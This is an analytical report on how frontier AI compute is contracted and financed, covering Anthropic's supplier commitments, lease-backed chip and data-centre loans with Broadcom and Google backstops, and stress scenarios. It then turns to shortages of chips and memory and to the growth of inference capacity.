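| OpenAI, Oracle | More than 300 | 4.5 | About 5 years | Not published |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | 250 | | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic, Broadcom | 161 | 5, together with Google | 5-year leases | Only after a default |
| OpenAI, Amazon | 138 | | 8 years for the latest 100 | Not published |
| Anthropic, Google | At least 121 | 5, together with Broadcom | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
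| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to 121 | | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least 110 | Up to 5 | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least 45 | | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic, Nscale | Up to 45 | | Into 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed targets |
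| Anthropic, Lambda | 41 | | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to lease a building in time |

The SpaceX contract is much shorter than the others, so comparing totals understates its yearly cost. At full delivery it costs $37 billion a year, compared with about $16.5 billion for Google and $11 billion for Amazon if their minimums are spread evenly over the terms.

Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop SpaceX's capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. But SpaceX can also end the contract with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic would have only that time to replace its largest source of compute by annual cost.

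### Why the published totals for Anthropic differ

Between late September and mid-November 2026, news organisations put Anthropic's future spending on compute at figures from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the difference comes from new contracts, but most of it is because the totals include different things.

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It covers six partners: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX ($84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). Anthropic said about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up that 80%.

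Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, left the total for its deals blank. Tom's Hardware added up the deals it named and got $782 billion to $807 billion, the source of the "about $800 billion" in many reports. MarketWatch also arrived at up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. On 2 November, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion. The table shows how to get from the first figure to the last.

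| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Reuters' total, 29 September | 518 |
| Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | +53 |
| Nscale and Lambda, which Reuters had not counted | +86 |
| Google chips for 2028 to 2031, with no fixed price | +125 to 150 |
| Tom's Hardware's total, 26 October | 782 to 807 |
| Google chips with no fixed price, which Anthropic leaves out | −125 to −150 |
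| Other contracts, by subtraction | about +238 |
| Anthropic's own total, 2 November | 895 |

The last addition is probably mostly leases for data centres. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, at the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Broadcom's equipment accounts for at most $161.2 billion of that, which leaves at least $160 billion for other leases.

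*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), published on the day of the public filing, gives a different total, $542 billion to $567 billion. It adds the Google chips that have no fixed price to $417 billion of other commitments. Reuters dates the $417 billion figure to early 2026, so the total leaves out many later contracts.

Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion in commitments is the most complete, but it is not a debt. About $213.8 billion of it depends on contracts that one side can end or that require something else to happen first, such as the supplier finding finance or getting a permit, which leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

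By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects nearly all of it to come by 2045, with about half, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030. The amount expected by the end of 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $81 billion in October.

### What each side gains

Anthropic has gained far more compute than it could have bought outright. It expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to people who know its plans (New York Times, via The Indian Express). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building 3.5 GW would cost about $133 billion, almost as much as Anthropic had ever raised from investors. But it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its suppliers and their lenders paid for most of the rest.

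Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11% of its total revenue. The year's revenue was well above the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but this comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn that revenue.

Amazon's largest gain so far is on its shares in Anthropic. Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of notes that can convert into 1.84 billion shares. At the $70 to $78 per share that Anthropic proposed for its public offering, those shares would be worth roughly $130 billion to $145 billion. Amazon also owns a separate stake of about 9%.

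These stakes give the investors little formal control. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Amazon and Google receive non-voting shares. Their agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each company can waive its own limit.

The suppliers have also become dependent on their customers. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If OpenAI cut its spending, Microsoft would lose revenue and its stake in OpenAI would probably fall in value. SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, but it would lose about a third of its revenue if Anthropic left and nobody else rented the capacity.

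Critics call such deals circular because the companies that invest in an AI developer get the money back as payment for compute. This described Anthropic well in 2023, when its compute bill was more than ten times its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was well above its compute bill, so it could have paid for all its compute without its suppliers' investments. Circular funding matters more at OpenAI, which still depends heavily on investors, and its suppliers are among the largest of them.

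### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could favour their own models over Claude, or keep scarce computing power for their own products. They can see much of what Anthropic charges its customers and how much compute it needs, and could use this to compete with it. Anthropic acknowledges that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that these relationships have drawn attention from competition regulators.

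The large cloud providers have declined to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants and increasingly see it as a competitor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus. The reason may be scarcity rather than rivalry, since Amazon and Microsoft have long waiting lists for computing power and would probably have had to turn some customers away anyway. They also earn money from Anthropic in several ways, so they have a strong reason to keep supplying it.

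Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier mainly by being able to use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It spent years building software that assigns each task to a suitable chip across different clouds. Moving work to another provider would still be slow and expensive, and a rival cloud may have no capacity to spare.

Anthropic's longer-term plan is a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips and dedicated data centres itself while other companies provide the land, power and buildings. Anthropic expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to supply a growing share of its compute. It is already helping to design sites and buying cooling equipment so that builders can install it sooner. The programme would reduce Anthropic's dependence on the big cloud companies but not remove it, because the chips in its largest equipment lease, with Broadcom, are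 Google's TPUs.

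## How are data centres financed, and could the money run out?

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. Cloud companies own some of it, which they pay for from their profits and by selling bonds. Anthropic also leases chips and whole data centres more directly. Insurers, banks and investment funds provide most of the money for those by lending against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

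### Borrowing against a lease

In a typical deal, a new company borrows money, buys chips and leases them to an AI company. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the chips can be sold to repay the lenders. The lenders may also have a backstop, a stronger company's promise to cover some of their losses.

The new company is a special purpose vehicle, meaning it exists only for this deal. It has no other business that could fail, so lenders only have to judge the lease, the chips and the backstop.

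The vehicle also keeps the chips off other companies' books. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough from banks to buy the chips itself, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its own money in Google's chips.

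### The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026 investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. The purchase comes to roughly a million chips, at about $35,000 each including the racks. Quartz (2026) reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led the deal and that other investors took on about half of the debt.

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages averaging about $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the amount of equipment that could be sold if Anthropic stopped paying.

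The debt comes in three classes, which carry different risks.

| Class | Billions of dollars | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Last | No |

In its report for the quarter to May, Broadcom (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.

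Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle still owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $12 billion, the A lenders receive all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $22 billion, the A lenders are repaid in full, the B lenders recover $2 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. Broadcom's risk therefore depends on both Anthropic's finances and the value of used TPUs at the time.

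### What the backstop saves

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do. Once they have lent the full $24 billion, the difference is $0.66 billion a year. Interest on the A2 class would be about $1.4 billion a year, compared with about $2 billion at the B rate.

Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the backstop's value to lenders, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. That priority means they would probably have accepted less than 8.5% even without Broadcom's promise.

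Broadcom's backstop also affects how much Anthropic can borrow. Most of the $34.5 billion received an investment-grade rating, which agencies give to debt they consider fairly safe, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Insurance companies and pension funds buy a lot of this debt. Without Broadcom, Anthropic might have found lenders at 8.5% interest for a few billion dollars but not for $30 billion.

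Broadcom gives this support because it sells the racks. According to UA.News, Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

### Loans for the buildings

Investors have also lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres for these chips, with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. The sites are in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the data centres from the developers, and Anthropic rents the capacity from Fluidstack. Google backs Fluidstack's rent at all five.

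The Lake Mariner site, near Buffalo in New York, belongs to TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency miner that moved into data centres. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion to provide 378 megawatts, at 7.75% interest, which comes to about $248 million a year. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time.

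If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. But Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to fund finishing the buildings. Epoch AI thinks the 7.75% rate partly reflects the risk of delays.

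The building loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, compared with up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for the chips. The buildings should last much longer, and their power connections would be useful to almost any AI company.

According to The Decoder, Google has now backed ten projects in this way, with 2.4 GW of capacity, and could owe up to $44 billion if every lease defaulted. Its balance sheet shows only $815 million of this. Companies normally record a guarantee at its estimated value when they give it, which is far below the maximum if a default seems unlikely.

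### Is money the bottleneck?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly all of that amount. Epoch AI expects later loans to become larger and cheaper as lenders see Anthropic make its payments.

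This is good evidence that money was available, but weaker evidence about lending to a small company. The chip loan, which makes up about 70% of the total, dates from June 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion by May. Epoch AI argues, however, that much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Nearly all of the lending also had some support from Google or Broadcom. The only clear exception is the $4.5 billion B class, or 9% of the total.

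The opposing view comes from *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, which The Information published as sponsored content. It cites a McKinsey projection that data centre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion of investment. It also quotes executives at the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, whose views are milder than the headline.

Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said lenders worry that AI chips lose their value within about six years and that only a handful of large companies want to rent them. Fisher considers both worries exaggerated and sees coordination as a bigger problem than capital. A data centre can take years to build, while customers appear much faster, so a cloud company has to line up the site, the customer and the loan at the same time.

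Nick Robbins, a vice president at CoreWeave, said lenders will always finance construction for customers with investment-grade credit. That leaves out most young AI companies, unless a stronger company backs them. Nebius, for example, could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta promised to buy any computing capacity Nebius couldn't sell to others.

The two views are more compatible than their titles suggest. Money has been plentiful for projects with a financially strong customer or guarantor, but a smaller company without either can fail to get a loan even when it has a site and customers.

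On 26 October 2026 Broadcom announced a much larger deal, in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will provide $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom will pay the difference. It backed 87% of the debt in June, so lenders are now taking on more of the risk. If the whole $63 billion were outstanding, Broadcom's guarantee would not cover about $17 billion, nearly four times as much as in June, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion.

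Anthropic could also borrow more cheaply if it earned an investment-grade rating of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. But none of the three main agencies had published a rating by late October, so the BB+ may come from a smaller agency. Tony Trzcinka, who manages bond investments at Impax Asset Management, thinks Anthropic's current debt is low enough for investment grade, but that the rating depends on how the agencies judge its future commitments, short history and circular ties with suppliers.

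The amounts still to come are much larger than anything investors have provided so far. Apollo (2026) describes the June loan as the start of a programme for more than 20 GW of computing capacity by 2028, for companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. At June's prices, 20 GW would cost close to $700 billion for chips and another $210 billion for buildings. By comparison, Anthropic's two chip loans total about $98 billion.

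### How much can the guarantors carry?

A backstop depends on the backing company's ability to pay, and the largest technology firms are spending heavily themselves. In 2025 Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in cash and Meta's about $116 billion, according to their annual results. Each company's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about a fifth more than that, at roughly $200 billion for Alphabet and $140 billion for Meta. Their cash flow has probably grown since, but they also pay dividends and have other uses for the money.

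Hyperscalers can fill the gap by borrowing. Reuters reported in November that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. They are very profitable, so they could probably keep borrowing at this rate for some years. But investors do not always welcome new AI debt. When SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, their price immediately fell so sharply that it stunned lenders.

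Broadcom has less financial flexibility than Google. In early May it had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt, and its operations had brought in $18.8 billion over six months. It had also made binding commitments to buy $128 billion of goods by the end of its 2028 financial year, nearly all of it Google's TPUs, according to the Financial Times' sources.

Broadcom must pay $55 billion of this in its 2027 financial year, about one and a half times what its operations would bring in over a year at that six-month rate. It therefore needs outside investors to take over the purchases, as Apollo did in June. If investors stopped doing this, Broadcom would have to borrow heavily or find other buyers for the chips.

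Suppliers also depend heavily on two AI companies. Microsoft, for example, depends on OpenAI, and SpaceX depends on Anthropic. Broadcom's five largest end customers account for about 45% of its revenue. A supplier that lost one of these customers would have less income just when it might have to honour its guarantees or find new tenants.

Circular financing adds to this dependence. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies the chips that Anthropic leases and guarantees the rent on the buildings that will hold them. Broadcom sells the racks, guarantees the loan that pays for them and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments. Broadcom could therefore end up lending Anthropic the money to repay debt that Broadcom itself guarantees. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic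 up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

These arrangements can exist alongside real demand for AI. Anthropic's customers already pay it more than its whole compute bill. In the Straits Times' *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (2026; the headline gives the $35 billion loan in Singapore dollars), Joe Allen, a credit investor at Bright Meadow, said that some people had doubted a year earlier whether demand could support all the spending on infrastructure, but that the shortage of infrastructure was still the limit. If demand did fall short, however, the same few companies would lose money in several ways at once.

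The Bank of England also warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would never arrive. All three would hit Google if Anthropic failed, since Google has a stake in it, has guaranteed rents and expects at least $121 billion from their cloud contract.

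Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says the guarantees may reduce the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system as a whole. A lender to Lake Mariner and a lender to Anthropic's chip vehicle hold different loans, but both depend on Anthropic paying its rent.

The October deal suggests that money did not limit AI construction in 2026, and none of the evidence above shows that it did. But money could quickly become a limit again, because lenders rely on a few guarantors, and those guarantors rely on the growth of the AI companies they support.

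### What if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing?

Anthropic orders capacity so far ahead that it would have to pay for idle computers if demand fell short. Many large businesses still use AI only for basic tasks, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), so demand could grow more slowly than Anthropic expects.

Revenue could also fall if customers move to other models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Several companies sell similar products, and prices are dropping. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

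How long Anthropic could cope depends on its spending commitments, which by 10 November came to about $452 billion before the end of 2030. Of that, $71 billion falls due by September 2027, and the rest averages $117 billion a year. The table shows a year with $117 billion of committed spending at three levels of revenue. It assumes that Anthropic orders no more compute and that its other costs stay at a third of revenue, as in the third quarter of 2026 excluding the donation charge.

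| Billions of dollars a year | Revenue meets Anthropic's 2028 forecast | Revenue stalls | Revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 195 | 100 | 60 |
| Compute already ordered | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| Other costs | 65 | 33 | 20 |
| Left over | +13 | −50 | −77 |
| Years until reserves run out | | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September, and its public share offering provides another $81 billion. These reserves would give it several years to adjust. OpenAI is using up its cash much faster and would probably have less time.

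In the middle column, Anthropic's shareholders would bear the first losses. Anthropic would spend the money they had invested, and its share price would probably fall long before the cash ran out. It could also afford little additional compute, so its models might fall behind and its revenue might drop further.

Anthropic would probably give notice on its SpaceX contract early on, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The contract originally cost $15 billion a year, but Anthropic has since expanded it, and all the capacity now on order would cost about $37 billion a year. In a year when Anthropic was paying for all of it, ending the contract would reduce the shortfall from $50 billion to about $13 billion. SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue unless it found another tenant or used the chips for its own models. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and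 Microsoft have no similar termination clause.

If its cash ran low, Anthropic could borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google by issuing convertible notes. Broadcom's notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic missed certain revenue targets, the rate would rise to 13%, and Broadcom could exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price. A note for $10 billion would then convert into shares worth about $11.8 billion. The conversion would leave other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and Broadcom would still lose money if Anthropic failed.

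If Anthropic then stopped paying rent on its chips, the B lenders would be the first lenders to lose money. Broadcom would have to pay only after the racks were sold, if the sale didn't raise enough to repay the A lenders. Its maximum exposure is $29 billion on the June deal and about $43 billion on the October deal, so it could owe up to $72 billion if the racks were worthless and both exposures peaked at the same time. That is nearly four times the cash it held in May. Lenders to the October deal would also lose money on the part Broadcom does not back.

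If Fluidstack stopped paying rent, the buildings' owners would turn to Google. Google could owe up to $44 billion across all the projects it backs. That is only slightly more than a quarter of the cash its operations brought in during 2025, and the rent would probably fall due over many years. Google would also lose money on its Anthropic shares and revenue from its cloud contract with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft would face the same kinds of losses.

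If Anthropic alone failed, other companies would probably want the chips and buildings. Google could use the TPUs for its own models or its cloud customers, and Google or Broadcom could take over many of the leases. Robbins says that even much older Nvidia chips, such as the V100 and A100, still earn good returns, although CoreWeave has an interest in saying so. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to pass on than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

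If demand for AI fell everywhere, many owners would try to sell or rent out their chips at the same time. Prices would drop just as Broadcom needed to sell, so its guarantees would be most expensive when it was least able to pay for them. Cheaper compute would help the AI companies that survived. A model that costs $490 million to train at $2 per chip-hour would cost $245 million at $1.

If the money ran out, construction would suffer more than the capacity already running. Lenders could stop paying for racks that had not arrived, and developers would struggle to borrow for new sites. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so AI companies would not feel the full effect for about two years.

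## Can enough chips and memory be made?

In 2026 AI companies could pay for more chips than factories could make. Even Nvidia could not get enough supplies to meet its customers' plans. In November demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The shortage starts with chip parts that only a few companies can make.

### From a design to a working rack

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips used outside China. Firms such as Marvell and Alchip help Amazon's Annapurna Labs with Trainium, much as Broadcom helps Google with its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

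The designs go to TSMC, which makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, on silicon wafers. Memory makers stack memory chips to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to a logic die much faster than ordinary memory can. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. AI chips need this advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the dies and the memory. Foxconn and other electronics manufacturers build the packaged chips into racks, and data centre operators connect the racks to power, cooling and networks.

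| Step | Main suppliers | How long new capacity takes | Short in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | Several years for a new factory | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years for a new factory | Yes, severely |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About a year, judging by 2025 | Yes, but less than in 2024 |
| Assembly and installation | Foxconn and others, data centre operators | About two years for a gigawatt-scale site | Yes, for land, power and buildings |

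By the end of 2025, the bottleneck in AI chip production had moved from advanced packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how much of each component the four American designers used. In late 2024 and early 2025, they took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to 80% to 85% by the end of 2025.

Logic dies were easier to get, because TSMC also makes them for phones, computers and networking equipment. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. That reserve is shrinking because Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI will take a larger share of production. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, Scientific American reports,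 but customers were asking for more. In November Nvidia was still trying to secure more wafers and packaging.

### Why memory is so scarce

The HBM shortage began with two sources of demand. Chinese companies bought heavily before new American export controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. The controls then closed off the Chinese market, but American designers were moving to chips that need far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all the world's HBM.

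Memory's share of chip component costs also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's price were at an extreme of its likely range. Logic dies accounted for only 13%. The four designers' total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. These sums exclude the racks, networking, cooling and buildings around the chips.

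Memory makers have already sold much of what they will produce over the next few years. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that they had finished most of their negotiations over 2027 capacity by August 2026. DonanımHaber's *Samsung'un bellek üretim kapasitesi 2029'a kadar doldu* reports that Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and signed long-term contracts with ten large customers. Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity through 2030. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028.

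SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits if customers believe this, because they will then sign long contracts at high prices. Its revenue in the third quarter was more than four times as high as a year earlier. But the forecast fits the time it takes to build new plants. One of the company's new plants, which will cost $13 billion, will not open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*).

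Memory makers can also switch some production from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM needs much more wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so each switch makes ordinary memory scarcer. Industry sources estimate that the large manufacturers can meet only 60% to 70% of demand. eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027* gives the same range for ordinary memory alone, which suggests that AI companies cannot relieve their shortage much further by taking production capacity from memory for phones and personal computers.

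Large customers are trying to speed up the construction of memory factories. Some have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest patterns on chips. Samsung's contracts may include advance payments and limits on how far prices can move, which would make it less risky to build a factory years before the demand arrives. Anthropic's leases similarly helped data centre developers borrow money. But a memory factory takes longer to build than a data centre, so money committed in 2026 will add little to supply before the end of the decade.

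### How fast chip capacity is growing

Despite these shortages, production is growing fast. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Part of this growth comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and the rest comes from higher spending.

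In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT, quarterly sales of computing power were growing about sixfold per year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

The world's total computing power grew faster than 2.5 times a year for a while because the surge of 2023 was still raising the growth rate. The total roughly tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will settle at about the same rate. It was already close between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, when the total grew 2.6 times.

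Shipments of Google's TPUs grew much faster than the market in 2026. Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled from one quarter to the next, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents in its third financial quarter, which ended in early August. The number of chips rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Google and Broadcom do not publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from Broadcom's earnings and production costs. These estimates are less certain than Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, which discloses more about its sales.

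### What custom chips change

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which a company designs for its own data centres and kinds of work. Both companies now supply them to others too. Google's TPU customers include Apple, Meta, Oracle and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, which Broadcom began shipping in 2026.

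Custom chips give an AI company a second source when Nvidia is sold out, help it bargain over price, and protect it if one chip maker runs into trouble. Ming-Chi Kuo, a supply chain analyst, thinks Google has gained from the uncertainty since Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Nvidia's chips still provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, but analysts at Omdia expect custom chips to overtake Nvidia's type of chip in units sold as soon as 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*.

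But these alternatives come from the same factories. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that TSMC makes the seventh-generation TPU on the same 3-nanometre process as Nvidia's Rubin chips, and that each TPU needs 192 gigabytes of HBM. The newer TPU 8i needs 288 gigabytes, as much as an Nvidia B300. Nvidia cannot buy the HBM that SK Hynix sells for TPUs, and Google is short of supplies too. Trainium depends on the same three components.

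An alliance with Google or Amazon therefore gets an AI company chips and memory sooner but does little to relieve the shortage. Total output rises only if a custom chip gets more work out of each wafer and each gigabyte of memory. Google is trying to do this with software that moves temporary data out of HBM and into ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. This saves HBM, the scarcest component, but uses more ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

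By Kuo's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic want most of the TPUs Google will ship in 2028 and 2029. He expects Google to ship 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, compared with a pace of about 3.2 million a year in Broadcom's third quarter, and 30 to 33 million in 2028 and 2029 combined. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports that, by his count, OpenAI will seek about 12 million TPUs over those two years and Anthropic about 14 million. That would leave only 4 to 7 million for Google and all its other customers, fewer than he expects Google to ship in 2027 alone. Either the two companies will not get all the TPUs they want, or the shipment estimates are incomplete.

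### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold.

Epoch AI estimated supply by assuming that every chip in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

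A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, and the speed of the chip's calculations limits this stage. It then generates its reply one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from HBM, along with stored data about the text so far. The speed at which data can leave the memory usually limits this second stage.

Suppose a rack of 72 chips serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the two kinds of work take the following times:

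- Calculation: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- Moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

Fetching the weights takes 869 milliseconds, however many users share them. The rack can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time. With 100 users, moving the data takes 919 milliseconds and the calculations take only 150. With 869 users, both take about 1.3 seconds, so the rack serves almost nine times as many people in 42% more time. Beyond that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's total output.

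Long inputs make this sharing much less effective. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical for a programming agent, the balance point falls from 869 users to 130.

Epoch AI also allowed for a common shortcut, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. It then adjusted the results to match 111 tests on real hardware. This adjustment cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. On this basis, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

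Epoch AI based its growth projection on two trends. The chips' total calculation speed was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and their memory speed by a factor of 4.1. Epoch AI projected growth at the lower rate because the slower trend limits output in the long run.

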